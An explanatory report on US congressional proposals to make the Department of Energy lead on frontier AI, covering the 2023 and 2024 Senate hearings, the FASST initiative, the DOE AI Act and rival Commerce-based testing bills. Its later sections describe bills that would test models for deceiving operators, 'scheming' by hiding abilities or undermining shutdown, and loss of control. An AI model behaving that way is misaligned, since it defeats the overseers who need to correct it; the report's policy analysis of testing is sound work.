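# Congressional proposals to give the Department of Energy a lead role in frontier AI

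## Why Congress considered the Department of Energy for AI

Since 2023, several members of Congress have proposed that the US Department of Energy (DOE) lead the federal government's work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models. DOE owns or funds 17 national laboratories and operates some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Other members would give some or all of the work to the Department of Commerce, whose standards agency, NIST, has a program on AI risk, or to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much university research.

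Leading on AI could mean either of two jobs. DOE could build advanced AI for government purposes, such as designing materials, running the power grid or maintaining nuclear weapons. Or it could test private companies' models to find out, for instance, whether a chatbot would help an amateur make a pathogen. An agency can be well suited to one job but not the other, and speakers have not always made clear which they meant.

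### Why an energy department owns supercomputers

Most of the Department of Energy's (DOE) budget request for fiscal year 2024 was for nuclear security and basic science. The department's *Budget in Brief* (2023) puts the total request at $52 billion. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, accounted for 46% of it, and the Office of Science, which funds basic research, for 17%. Energy efficiency and renewable energy accounted for only 7%.

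DOE's mix of open and secret research goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. After the war, a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the work with a mission to do both kinds of research, and DOE later inherited the laboratories and that mission. David Turk, deputy secretary of energy under President Biden, emphasized this history. Turk (2023) argued in *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk* that, unlike with the bomb, the country was "not starting from zero" on AI because Congress had already paid for the computers.

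The department has those computers in large part because of its nuclear weapons work. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, so the weapons laboratories use simulations, which need very large computers, to judge whether ageing warheads still work. The latest round of construction was the Exascale Computing Project, a $1.8 billion effort that NNSA ran jointly with the Office of Science. An exascale computer does at least a quintillion (a billion billion) calculations per second. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed that mark in May 2022. According to *Statement of Andrew Wheeler* (Wheeler, 2023), Frontier has nearly 40,000 graphics processors, the kind of chip that companies also use to train AI. Wheeler's employer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), built the machine.

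DOE also produces a large amount of scientific data. Turk described it as the largest producer of both classified and unclassified scientific data, and outside scientists run experiments on large shared instruments at its 34 user facilities. The department has its own intelligence branch and secure computing, so its staff can train or examine a model on material that most companies never see.

The laboratories had their own reasons to want an AI program. *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023) reported that by the summer of 2023 the exascale project was about to end and staff were briefing congressional offices on a successor. A DOE advisory committee warned that uncertainty about what came next might drive people into industry. Rick Stevens, who heads computing research at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and was a leading advocate of the new program,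 said it could be several times the size of the exascale project. Stevens said that only DOE and NNSA could do this kind of research, but that DOE was "probably not the right organization" to lead on monitoring and regulation, a distinction that later debates often blurred. Testing is hard to place in either category, since a laboratory can measure what a model does without having power over the company that made it.

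### Laws, and the money to carry them out

A member who wants to give DOE such a job introduces a bill, which goes to the committee that handles the subject. For DOE's civilian programs in the Senate, that is the Committee on Energy and Natural Resources (the Energy Committee). The committee can hold hearings, rewrite the text and vote to send it to the full chamber, but most bills die because the committee does not act on them. Both chambers must pass the same text before the bill goes to the president to sign. Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by the end dies. To revive it, the sponsor has to introduce it again in the next Congress and start over in committee.

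Even if Congress passes a bill authorizing billions of dollars for a program, it may provide no money. An authorization is a law that creates a program or permits spending on it. The money comes from a separate law, an appropriation, which different committees write, normally every year. An agency that already has funds can also start work under its older, broader powers before Congress authorizes the specific program. DOE formed its exascale initiative in 2016, according to Wheeler, and the Energy Committee's authorization came in the 2017–2018 Congress.

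In August 2023, funding looked like the harder problem. Congress had capped spending, and both chambers were proposing to cut the budget of DOE's advanced computing research office by 5%, to just over $1 billion. Taylor reported that Stevens hoped for a special appropriation. Dan Reed, who chaired the office's advisory committee, thought only emergency money outside the regular budget could work.

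### The hearing of 7 September 2023

A month later, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee took up the question. Its *Full Committee Hearing to Examine Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists four witnesses: Turk, Stevens, Wheeler and Anna Puglisi, a China specialist at Georgetown University. Two worked for DOE or one of its laboratories, and a third worked for a company that sells supercomputers to DOE. The senators heard the case for DOE but no testimony from rival agencies such as Commerce or NSF.

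Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the committee, said that DOE's computers, expertise and experience with large volumes of data gave it "natural leadership" on AI. He also warned against "creating duplicate new programs at other agencies" when Congress could strengthen the ones it had. He did not name the agencies. Both remarks appear in Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, and Taylor (2023) highlights them in *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research*, written for the American Institute of Physics.

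Manchin emphasized competition with China. He said Chinese AI investment would pass $26 billion a year by 2026, while the US government was spending about $3.3 billion. He was comparing a forecast with then-current spending. Stevens (2023), in *Testimony of Rick Stevens*, estimated that Chinese public investment was then between $2 billion and $9 billion a year, said hard numbers were difficult to obtain, and gave $26 billion as the upper end for 2026. Manchin and Wheeler both said the United States had regained the lead in supercomputers, but DOE's advisory committee had concluded that summer that China had at least matched the United States.

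Manchin also worried about misuse. He described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training asked chatbots for help causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four pathogens and named DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders. He asked what DOE could do about that.

Turk answered that DOE could develop methods for "red-teaming" models, which means attacking them on purpose to find harmful behavior. Companies could not do all of this alone, Turk argued, because much of the information about the threats is secret. NNSA was already using its knowledge of nuclear weapons to work out how far AI might shorten another country's path to a bomb, and was working with industry to analyze what models produced. This is a good argument about nuclear weapons, since a tester has to recognize a correct answer and few people outside the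 weapons laboratories can. It is weaker for biology, the subject of Manchin's question, where Turk himself spoke of working with the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services.

Puglisi was more cautious about the class experiment. She said there is a lot of biology between having a genetic sequence and causing large-scale damage.

Stevens said that two problems needed solving, the first of which was scale. NIST's framework for managing AI risk relied on people to judge each model, but by his count more than 1,000 large language models were in circulation in the United States and more than 100 in China. He said people could not keep up, so the government would need supercomputers and other AI systems to assess the models. The second problem was alignment, or building models that reliably act in line with human values. According to Rev's transcript, he said that companies,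 laboratories and universities all lacked a solution, and that finding one was "a fundamental research task."

DOE could do all of this without being the regulator. In written testimony, Stevens called the department a "trusted neutral party" that could develop risk assessment techniques and make them available to whichever regulators were responsible. This was consistent with what he had said in August. DOE's neutrality is open to question, though, because in the same testimony he asked for it to become a primary developer of AI models for science and national security.

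Stevens argued that DOE should build its own models rather than rely only on buying commercial ones such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He wrote that researchers should use commercial systems wherever those were the best tool, but that companies would never train deeply on DOE's data, which he put at thousands of times more scientific data than the largest models had seen. Scientists also needed models with known training data and outputs they could check, and some of the work had to happen inside secure facilities. He wanted an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and told the senators that DOE was the only agency with all the resources for it. His points about data and security support giving DOE capable models that it can adapt and run in its own facilities. They are weaker support for having DOE train the most powerful models itself, which Stevens estimated takes research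 groups of about 1,000 people.

John Barrasso of Wyoming, the committee's senior Republican, supported DOE's work on AI in general terms but spent most of his time discussing espionage. He said that more than 4,000 Chinese nationals who were not US residents worked at the laboratories as of 2021, and that Beijing could pressure their families. Puglisi (2023), in *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources*, cited China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires all citizens and organizations to assist intelligence work, regardless of a scientist's personal wishes. Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer for East Asia, wanted to tighten reporting of foreign money and talent-recruitment contracts and to allow access to US facilities only where China shared data in return. She also warned that shutting out foreign scientists would benefit China.

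Barrasso asked whether the benefits of employing Chinese nationals outweighed the risks. Turk listed safeguards, including a ban on laboratory staff joining foreign talent programs and extra restrictions in six sensitive fields, one of which is AI. Stevens added that over 60% of computer science graduate students in the United States were foreign-born and that the laboratories could not build advanced AI without them. The exchange was awkward for DOE's supporters because DOE was a target for the same secrets that qualified it for the work.

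Wheeler spoke for the supercomputer industry. His company, HPE, had built all three of DOE's exascale systems and stood to gain from a fourth. He said that training the largest AI models is a supercomputing problem, and that the exascale program had shown how public money and private engineering could solve such a problem. In his written statement, he wrote that ordinary servers and the traditional public cloud are neither efficient nor sufficient for this training.

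The remaining senators mostly asked about uses of AI close to home:

- Lisa Murkowski (Alaska) asked about faster permits and about states with too little data to feed a model, and Angus King (Maine) about the backlog of power projects waiting to join the grid.
- Mark Kelly (Arizona) asked about detecting wildfires, and Mazie Hirono (Hawaii) about disinformation after the Maui fire. Hirono also said that the Justice Department's earlier China Initiative had led to misguided prosecutions of researchers.
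- Catherine Cortez Masto (Nevada) and John Hickenlooper (Colorado) pressed on training workers, and John Hoeven (North Dakota) on rivals hiring laboratory staff away.
- Josh Hawley (Missouri) used his time on radioactive contamination around St. Louis and did not ask about AI at all.

Only Maria Cantwell of Washington, who also chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, asked directly about the division of labor between agencies. She asked how NIST and DOE could work together to assess risk. Stevens said the two were already discussing combining DOE's computers with NIST's framework, and that NIST was taking part in the laboratories' working groups. He described a partnership and did not suggest that either agency should take over the other's work.

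### From the hearing to FASST

Turk had brought a proposal to the hearing, called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, or FASST. It drew on seven meetings held over four years with more than 1,300 researchers, and on the report that laboratory staff wrote from those meetings. *FASST & Related AI Initiatives* (Hoisie, 2025), a set of slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory, summarizes the duties that President Biden's October 2023 executive order gave DOE. DOE was to help build foundation models, which are general-purpose models that users can adapt to many tasks, for science, energy and security. Through NNSA, it was also to lead work on reducing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks of AI, and to develop tools for evaluating whether models could produce such threats. Meanwhile, Commerce set up its own model-testing body, the AI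 Safety Institute.

DOE launched FASST publicly on 7 May 2024. Helena Fu, the DOE official in charge of emerging technologies, said it would take on problems that the private sector would not or could not invest in, according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). The Department of Energy's *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes four parts of the plan. DOE would prepare its classified and unclassified data for AI training and work with private partners to build more energy-efficient supercomputers. It would use these computers to train and test large scientific models, then apply the models to its missions, for example by connecting them to robotic laboratories that run experiments on their own.

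DOE expected that building AI models at this scale would teach it how to predict and manage their behavior, which was also part of the case for testing. It is unclear how far those lessons would apply to commercial chatbots. Fu had said that FASST was less about general models of that kind than about models that handle the language of biology, chemistry or physics.

DOE was much vaguer about cost. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, told Axios that the president's $455 million budget request was a starting point and that the program would arguably need tens of billions over five years. Stevens thought it would take about 2,000 more staff, according to a filing by the software trade group SIIA (2024). When DOE published a roadmap that July, it promised "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" but gave no budget in its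 announcement, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In an accompanying fact sheet, quoted in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* (Dabbs, 2024), DOE conceded that the government lagged industry in some strategic areas of AI.

The funding figure commonly associated with FASST, $2.4 billion a year for five years, came from the DOE AI Act, a Senate bill to authorize the program, as Utility Dive reported. Hoisie's slides, dated 23 January 2025, divide the same annual total among the program's four parts: $1 billion, $700 million, $500 million and $200 million. A later slide repeats the diagram with question marks in place of the dollar amounts. The slides then introduce a "FASST 2.0" concept that starts with giving DOE scientists first-class access to leading AI models. The laboratories planned a first trial session for February 2025, using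 a model from OpenAI.

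## The case for Energy Department leadership: the Department of Energy AI Act

After the September 2023 hearing, Manchin turned his argument for DOE into legislation. On 10 July 2024, he and Lisa Murkowski introduced S. 4664, the Department of Energy AI Act (the DOE AI Act), to authorize FASST. Manchin was by then an independent, and the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Department of Energy AI Act*, lists one Republican cosponsor, Murkowski, and no Democrats.

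The sponsors made a larger claim for DOE in public than in the bill itself. *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (2024), a press release from Senator Lisa Murkowski's office, restates Manchin's 2023 case and says that DOE has what is "required for heading our country's artificial intelligence strategy." The bill's opening finding is that DOE "has a leading role to play" in using AI for its own missions in national security, science and energy, a claim almost any agency could make about its own work.

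### What the bill would have set up

The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), as introduced, would have given DOE 180 days to start a centralized AI program. The program had the same four components as the FASST plan DOE had announced in May: data, computing, models and applications. The computing component included open and classified machines, as well as testbeds for new hardware and software. Within three years, DOE would have had to develop "best-in-class" foundation models for open science and national security, and start research on AI risks and alignment.

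The bill defines frontier AI as the "leading edge of AI research that remains unexplored," including models that exceed the best existing ones, and adds any model with more than one trillion parameters. Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training, so the threshold measures size rather than capability. A badly trained model could exceed it while a very capable one fell below it. This mattered little in practice because the definition triggered no duties for anyone outside DOE.

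Under the bill's definition, a foundation model must perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. Read literally, the bill required DOE to build models with dangerous abilities for open science, which the sponsors presumably did not intend.

The bill authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. The annual amount is more than the entire Exascale Computing Project cost and about five times the president's budget request for FASST.

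National laboratories would compete to host at least eight AI research centers, each with a goal to reach within seven years. Each center would get at least $30 million a year, so eight would get at least $240 million, a tenth of the annual total. The bill would reserve at least another tenth for education and training, leaving about $1.92 billion a year for the energy secretary to divide.

The centers' minimum funding of $30 million would not pay for the kind of frontier AI group that Stevens described to the committee in 2023, since it comes to $30,000 per person for 1,000 people. The centers look more like teams for applying AI to particular problems on DOE's shared computers. DOE would also have to hire and train at least 500 new researchers, a quarter of the extra staff that Stevens thought FASST needed.

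On testing, the bill required a program to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI systems. The energy secretary would consult the secretaries of defense, homeland security and commerce, along with the heads of national intelligence and the National Security Agency. DOE would draw up a taxonomy of risks relevant to its missions, covering at least the ability of AI to:

- generate information at a given level of classification
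- help produce nuclear weapons information
- help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or threats to infrastructure and energy
- help write malware and create other serious cyber threats
- undermine public trust in AI or in national security
- deceive a human operator or a computer system, or act against an operator's goals
- act autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions.

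Deception and unwanted autonomy are unusual subjects for an energy bill. They concern what a model might do without being asked, whereas the weapons and malware entries concern people misusing a model. The bill did not set a test that models had to pass or a threshold for unacceptable risk.

The Department of Energy AI Act did not give DOE authority over private developers. It did not create a licensing system, require developers to submit models for testing, or let DOE block a release. Instead, it required DOE to seek partnerships with companies and nonprofits. Manchin later said the bill would "verify the safety of new large language models," but DOE could do that only if the developer cooperated or had already released the model, and the developer could ignore the result.

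The bill would also establish an Office of Critical and Emerging Technology in law. DOE already had an office with nearly the same name, directed by Helena Fu, but a future energy secretary could close it more easily than one established by Congress. The office would look for gaps in US competitiveness, respond to surprises from new technologies, and send Congress a plan with a five-year budget projection.

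Other sections dealt with energy. DOE would use AI to speed up federal permitting, which Murkowski wanted for energy and mineral projects in Alaska. It would also report on data centers' power needs. Federal energy regulators would start writing a rule on using AI and other automation to process power plants' requests to connect to the grid.

### The hearing of 12 September 2024

Two months later the Energy Committee held a hearing on the DOE AI Act and on bills about quantum computing and cybersecurity. The witnesses were Fu, Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Divyansh Kaushik, by then a senior fellow at American Policy Ventures. Charles McMillan, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, was also due to testify but had died in a car accident the week before. As in 2023, nobody from NSF or the Commerce Department testified.

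The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee transcript *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025) lists the bill's outside supporters. AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron, which make or design the kinds of chips, memory or computers the program would need, signed a letter supporting the bill. No developer of frontier AI models signed it. The Energy Sciences Coalition, an alliance that lobbies for DOE research funding, sent a separate statement of support.

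Manchin argued that government research was still needed despite private progress, because fields such as nuclear security and genomics lacked an established commercial market. He also displayed a chart of countries' shares of high-quality AI research papers, with China at 37% and the United States at 13%, and said that it showed "how far we are behind." He said the committee had used papers because the US government did not trust China's spending figures.

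Kaushik gave a different assessment when John Hoeven asked how to measure who was ahead. He said that papers show who leads in basic research, but that American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta undisputedly led in frontier model capabilities. He added that the Chinese developer DeepSeek already had very competitive results. If he was right, the American lead owed more to private companies than to DOE. That weakens the argument that DOE had to build frontier AI to keep the country ahead, but not the argument about nuclear weapons and other government work.

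#### Would DOE's models be frontier AI?

*Testimony of Helena Fu* (2024) states that FASST would provide "frontier-scale AI systems" for science, energy and national security. Fu argued that the government needs its own technical capabilities to understand or govern AI, and that it could not leave strategic deterrence to outsiders.

At the hearing, Fu again distinguished FASST's models from commercial chatbots, this time by their training data. Angus King had asked ChatGPT for a poem about the committee, and the poem wrongly listed a senator from Texas as a member. Fu said that commercial models learned from text people had put on the internet, while FASST would train on scientific data whose origin DOE could trust. The resulting models would follow the laws of mathematics, biology or physics, which matters if an operator uses one to run a power grid.

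Such a model could be the best in the world at predicting how a material behaves and still be unable to write a business letter. Most people use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose systems, so a specialist model would not qualify, however useful it was. It could still count under the bill if it had more than a trillion parameters. Gleason said that Oak Ridge had worked with AMD and Microsoft on software that could train a model of that size on the Frontier supercomputer. That is evidence that DOE's machines could handle the scale, but not that the resulting model would match a commercial one.

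Fu also overstated the distinction between scientific data and human writing. Her written testimony called faster permitting a core investment of FASST. It also described PolicyAI, a testbed for a language model to help with environmental reviews, which are human-written documents.

The bill's findings described DOE's data as a unique asset for developing frontier models "rapidly." Gleason was more cautious, telling Murkowski that data has little value for AI until someone has organized it and, in some cases, labeled it, and that many people underestimate the work involved. He considered this work the most important part of FASST, if not the most exciting.

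#### Did the National Science Foundation duplicate DOE?

Manchin opened the questioning by asking why Congress should "reinvent the wheel" at NSF when DOE already had the computers and the expertise. He asked Fu whether the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that supported chip manufacturing and research, had given NSF money to recreate DOE's work.

Fu did not agree. She said that NSF trained people and gave grants to institutions across the country, while DOE took on specific problems that needed large teams and machines. Gleason said that NSF gave universities and students broad access to AI tools, and the laboratories supplied the most advanced capabilities. Kaushik said that NSF paid for basic research without near-term uses, while DOE focused on "moonshots" and national security. Later in the hearing, he blurred this distinction by complaining that NSF had funded work on hypersonics,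 a military technology, as basic research.

The main example in the dispute was the National AI Research Resource, an NSF-led pilot that gives researchers access to computing and other AI tools. Fu said DOE had kept its older Summit supercomputer running longer, partly to support the pilot, and had provided testbeds. This is better evidence of cooperation than the witnesses' general assurances, but it also supports Manchin's argument because NSF was relying on a DOE machine.

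Manchin suspected the witnesses were being polite. Before closing the hearing, he told them that he had not wanted them to disparage NSF, but that they should not feel "muffled." He also said that DOE and its laboratories had asked Congress to avoid duplication in AI, and that Congress meant to do so. If so, officials had been more worried in private than Fu and Gleason were in public. A DOE official was unlikely to criticize another agency in the same administration, and the hearing could not settle the matter without an NSF witness.

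The Department of Energy AI Act required DOE to provide shared data, benchmarks and computing, which overlaps with the purpose of the NSF research resource, but the bill never mentioned NSF. NSF also had supporters in the Senate. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records a 19–7 vote on 31 July for the CREATE AI Act, which would put the research resource into law. Advocates were still asking Congress to do so in 2026, according to the legislative news site Legis1.

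#### Could the laboratories keep secrets and staff?

John Barrasso supported advanced computing research but argued that DOE was failing to protect it. He cited a 2022 report in which the intelligence company Strider Technologies said that China's Communist Party had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021. Barrasso said they later helped China develop military technologies. He also said that DOE had received an unclassified study of its counterintelligence work in April 2023, classified it, and refused to release it.

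Barrasso then asked why DOE still collaborated with researchers at the "Seven Sons of National Defense," a group of Chinese universities with military ties. Fu replied that DOE, as an agency, had no ongoing bilateral cooperation with those institutions. Her reply left open whether individual laboratory scientists worked with researchers there, which was closer to his question. She pointed to screening of foreign nationals and the safeguards that Turk had listed in 2023.

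Kaushik agreed with Barrasso that taxpayer-funded researchers should not work with the Seven Sons. But he said that DOE was ahead of other agencies on research security, and he warned against shutting out foreign scientists. By his figures, 59% of top-tier AI researchers worked in the United States, but only about 20% of them had earned their undergraduate degrees there. He wanted clearer boundaries between open and secret work, and better protection for research that laboratories do with companies.

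The laboratories were losing more staff to American companies than to other countries. When Hoeven asked whether staff were leaving for other countries, Fu said they were leaving for companies that paid "quite a lot more." Gleason could not think of a specific loss to another country but said "we lose a lot to industry." Both said that the people who stayed did so for the mission, and Fu added that DOE's machines and instruments attracted them.

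This is a serious problem for a plan to build frontier AI in government. Kaushik compared the laboratories to a restaurant with fancy knives and no Michelin-star chefs. The DOE AI Act offered training, grants, publicity and new degree programs to find its 500 researchers, but had no provisions on pay. More graduates would help with recruitment, though companies could hire them away too.

### A smaller bill in the House

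Six days after the hearing, Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, introduced H.R. 9671. FedScoop's *Energy Department's AI R&D work gets a boost in bipartisan House bill* reported that it resembled the Senate bill and would authorize FASST's activities. Williams spoke of keeping America's scientific advantage, while Bonamici spoke of safe AI and better energy efficiency.

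The U.S. House of Representatives' *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) authorized $300 million a year for fiscal years 2025 through 2030, an eighth of the annual amount in the DOE AI Act. The total was $1.8 billion, compared with $12 billion in the DOE AI Act. DOE would support at least two AI research institutes instead of eight laboratory centers, and hiring new researchers would be optional.

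H.R. 9671 also did more to align DOE's work with that of other agencies. DOE would have to coordinate its shared AI resources with NSF and avoid unnecessary duplication, the safeguard missing from Manchin's bill. Its policies on AI risk would have to be consistent with NIST's framework. DOE would still write a taxonomy of risks, but the bill did not list any risks or define frontier AI.

The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee approved the bill by voice vote after adopting three amendments. One required DOE to consult state and local governments for its report on data centers and energy, another required an assessment of how new data centers would affect the public's electricity supply, and the third was a package from Williams. MacKenzie's *In Pre-Election Push, Congress Sends AI Bills Through Committee* (2024), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, dates the vote to 25 September.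 It also reports that the group, which lobbies on AI policy, liked the bill for using existing government resources for safety and innovation.

### The November substitute

The Energy Committee replaced the text of the DOE AI Act before approving it on 19 November 2024. Manchin reported the new version, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), to the Senate two days later. It omitted the $2.4 billion a year, the centers' $30 million minimum, and the 10% share for education and training.

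DOE would still have had to set up at least eight centers and hire at least 500 researchers. Congress could have funded them through later appropriations, but supporters could not have cited an amount set in law when asking for the money.

The committee filed no written report with the bill, according to the tracking site LegiList, so there is no official explanation of the cut. Manchin did not explain it in his remarks that day either. In the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Energy and Natural Resources Committee Clears Record Amount of Pending Legislation* (2024), he worried about the national debt and said he would not let bills that cost the government money go further without a way to pay for them. He did not name those bills, and he separately mentioned the DOE AI Act as one he was "particularly proud" of.

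Other changes broadened the program and put more weight on security. At least one center would have to focus on applied energy. The list of AI risks gained two entries: vulnerability to data theft or tampering by hackers, and any other emerging risk the secretary identified.

The substitute also added a review of foreign visitors to the laboratories. It noted that about 40,000 foreign citizens had received access in fiscal year 2023, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia. DOE's counterintelligence director would write a policy for assessing visitors from countries that US intelligence considered a direct threat, and would advise a laboratory when a visitor looked risky. Laboratories could reject that advice, but DOE would have to tell Congress every quarter how often they did. The review was the only part of the new text with its own funding authorization, for "such sums as may be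 necessary."

This met part of Barrasso's complaint, because the department he accused of stonewalling would have given Congress regular figures on who was gaining access. But the review excluded employees of DOE and of the contractors that run the laboratories, including the laboratories' own scientists. It also did nothing about the study that DOE had classified.

No opposition to the bill appears in the committee's record. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Business Meeting to Consider Pending Legislation* (2024) shows that members approved it by voice vote in a batch with dozens of other bills, most of them about land and water. Five other bills went to roll-call votes that day, and two passed by only 10–9, so a senator who strongly objected to the DOE AI Act had a way to show it. But a voice vote does not record who was in favor, and the version the senators approved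 no longer authorized $12 billion.

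## Who should test frontier models: Energy or Commerce?

The DOE AI Act would have let a company refuse to have DOE test its models. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which would bar a company from releasing a frontier model without taking part in a DOE testing program. It is the strongest proposal in Congress for having DOE test private AI. Most rival bills would give that job to the Commerce Department.

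### What the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require

The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Anyone who takes steps to start a training run is also covered, so a developer's duties could begin before the model is finished.

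President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same threshold. Helena Fu of DOE brought it up at the September 2024 hearing, when John Hoeven asked how to measure who was ahead in AI. Hoeven said computing power is "just an input," and Fu agreed that it was an "imperfect" measure of what a model can do, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee transcript. A company that learned to train an equally capable model with less computing power would escape the law. The energy secretary could propose a better definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

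A covered developer would have to participate in the program and give DOE whatever it needed to run the tests. On request, that could include:

- the model's code
- the data used to train it
- its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model itself
- the interface engine or other software that puts it into use
- details of its training and design.

This is far more than a company reveals by letting testers type questions into a chatbot. With the weights and the code, DOE could run the model on its own machines, without the company's filters.

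Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these two duties. Deployment means selling, releasing or giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, including through an open-source release. A company that used a model only for its own research would not trigger the ban, but it would still have to take part in the program. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

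Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would keep a model from consumers until it met safety criteria. The bill's text is weaker, since it sets no passing score and does not expressly let DOE reject a model that does badly. But because it also does not define participation or give DOE a deadline for finishing a test, an energy secretary could decide that a developer had not participated until the tests were over, and a slow program would then delay releases. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a specialist blog post, similarly said that the bill gave DOE no regulatory oversight of developers but that the duty to provide information, backed by a penalty, amounted to "a de facto regulatory scheme."

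DOE would have 90 days to set up the program. The program would offer classified tests and use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, it would arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations. Each participant would receive a report on the risks DOE found.

The tests would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident." Some of these incidents are close to DOE's existing work, such as a threat to critical infrastructure or a foreign adversary's use of the model as a weapon. Others concern the model's own conduct, including "scheming," which means deceiving its operators by hiding its abilities or undermining attempts to shut it down. The list also includes serious harm to civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets, on which a nuclear weapons laboratory has no obvious expertise.

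The definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that gave a long answer when asked for a short one would technically qualify, so DOE would have to decide which failures mattered.

Within 360 days of enactment, DOE would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI, and would update it at least once a year. The plan would summarize the test results, recommend standards, certification and licensing rules, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. Separately, DOE would develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization." The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape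 human control.

The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. DOE's plan could also recommend a new agency, so DOE might test models for a few years and then hand the work to another agency.

The bill provides no new money, so DOE would have to test every frontier model on the US market with its existing budget. It would also need to hire people who are as good at attacking AI systems as the best hackers, which would be hard to do at the salaries its laboratories pay.

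### Why Hawley and Blumenthal wanted a testing program

Hawley's public case for the bill was mostly about AI companies. His office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) said the risks of Big Tech's AI were growing "unchecked and underreported" and promised a program to track concerns about national security, civil liberties and labor protections. In Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025), he said that under the current system "the corporations do whatever they want."

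These are reasons for the government to test models, but they support testing by Commerce as much as by DOE. The bill's text does not explain the choice of DOE either. It never mentions the national laboratories, their supercomputers or their knowledge of nuclear weapons, which were central to Manchin's case.

Hawley had been on the Energy Committee for both of its AI hearings but had not discussed DOE's AI work at either. In September 2024 he asked Shaun Gleason about Oak Ridge's part in the Manhattan Project, then called for compensation for people in Tennessee and Missouri exposed to radiation from nuclear waste. He spent the rest of his time on American companies that invest in Chinese AI.

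The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee rather than the Energy Committee. That hurt the bill's prospects, because the Commerce Committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, wanted "light" regulation of AI and had introduced a bill to let companies seek ten-year waivers from federal rules. FedScoop also noted that President Trump was moving away from Biden's safety-centered approach.

A year later, the sponsors were still asking for a vote. In September 2026, they wrote to congressional leaders, citing incidents in which swarms of AI agents had hacked public websites and arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections.

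A broader draft by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had not reached a floor vote either. Her TRUMP America AI Act, from March 2026, would set new liability standards and require third-party audits, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

### The bills that chose Commerce

Commerce already had a body that tested models, the AI Safety Institute at NIST. The Trump administration kept it in 2025 under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But no law required it to exist, so a commerce secretary could close it.

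The Future of AI Innovation Act was meant to fix that. Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper introduced it in 2024 with Republicans Blackburn and Todd Young of Indiana. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the 2026 version would establish CAISI in law, under a director chosen by the commerce secretary. The director would oversee evaluations of AI systems from the United States and its competitors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, included the bill's text in a wider draft law that year.

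Another group of senators focused on extreme risks. Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for addressing them in 2024. That December they turned it into the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, with Maggie Hassan also sponsoring it. MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Seeks to Create AI Safety Review Office in Commerce* says the bill would have set up an office in Commerce, led by a new under secretary for AI safety. The office would have worked on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other risks.

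The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024) also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it covered only models that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. Its sponsors filed it on 19 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended, so it had no real chance of passing.

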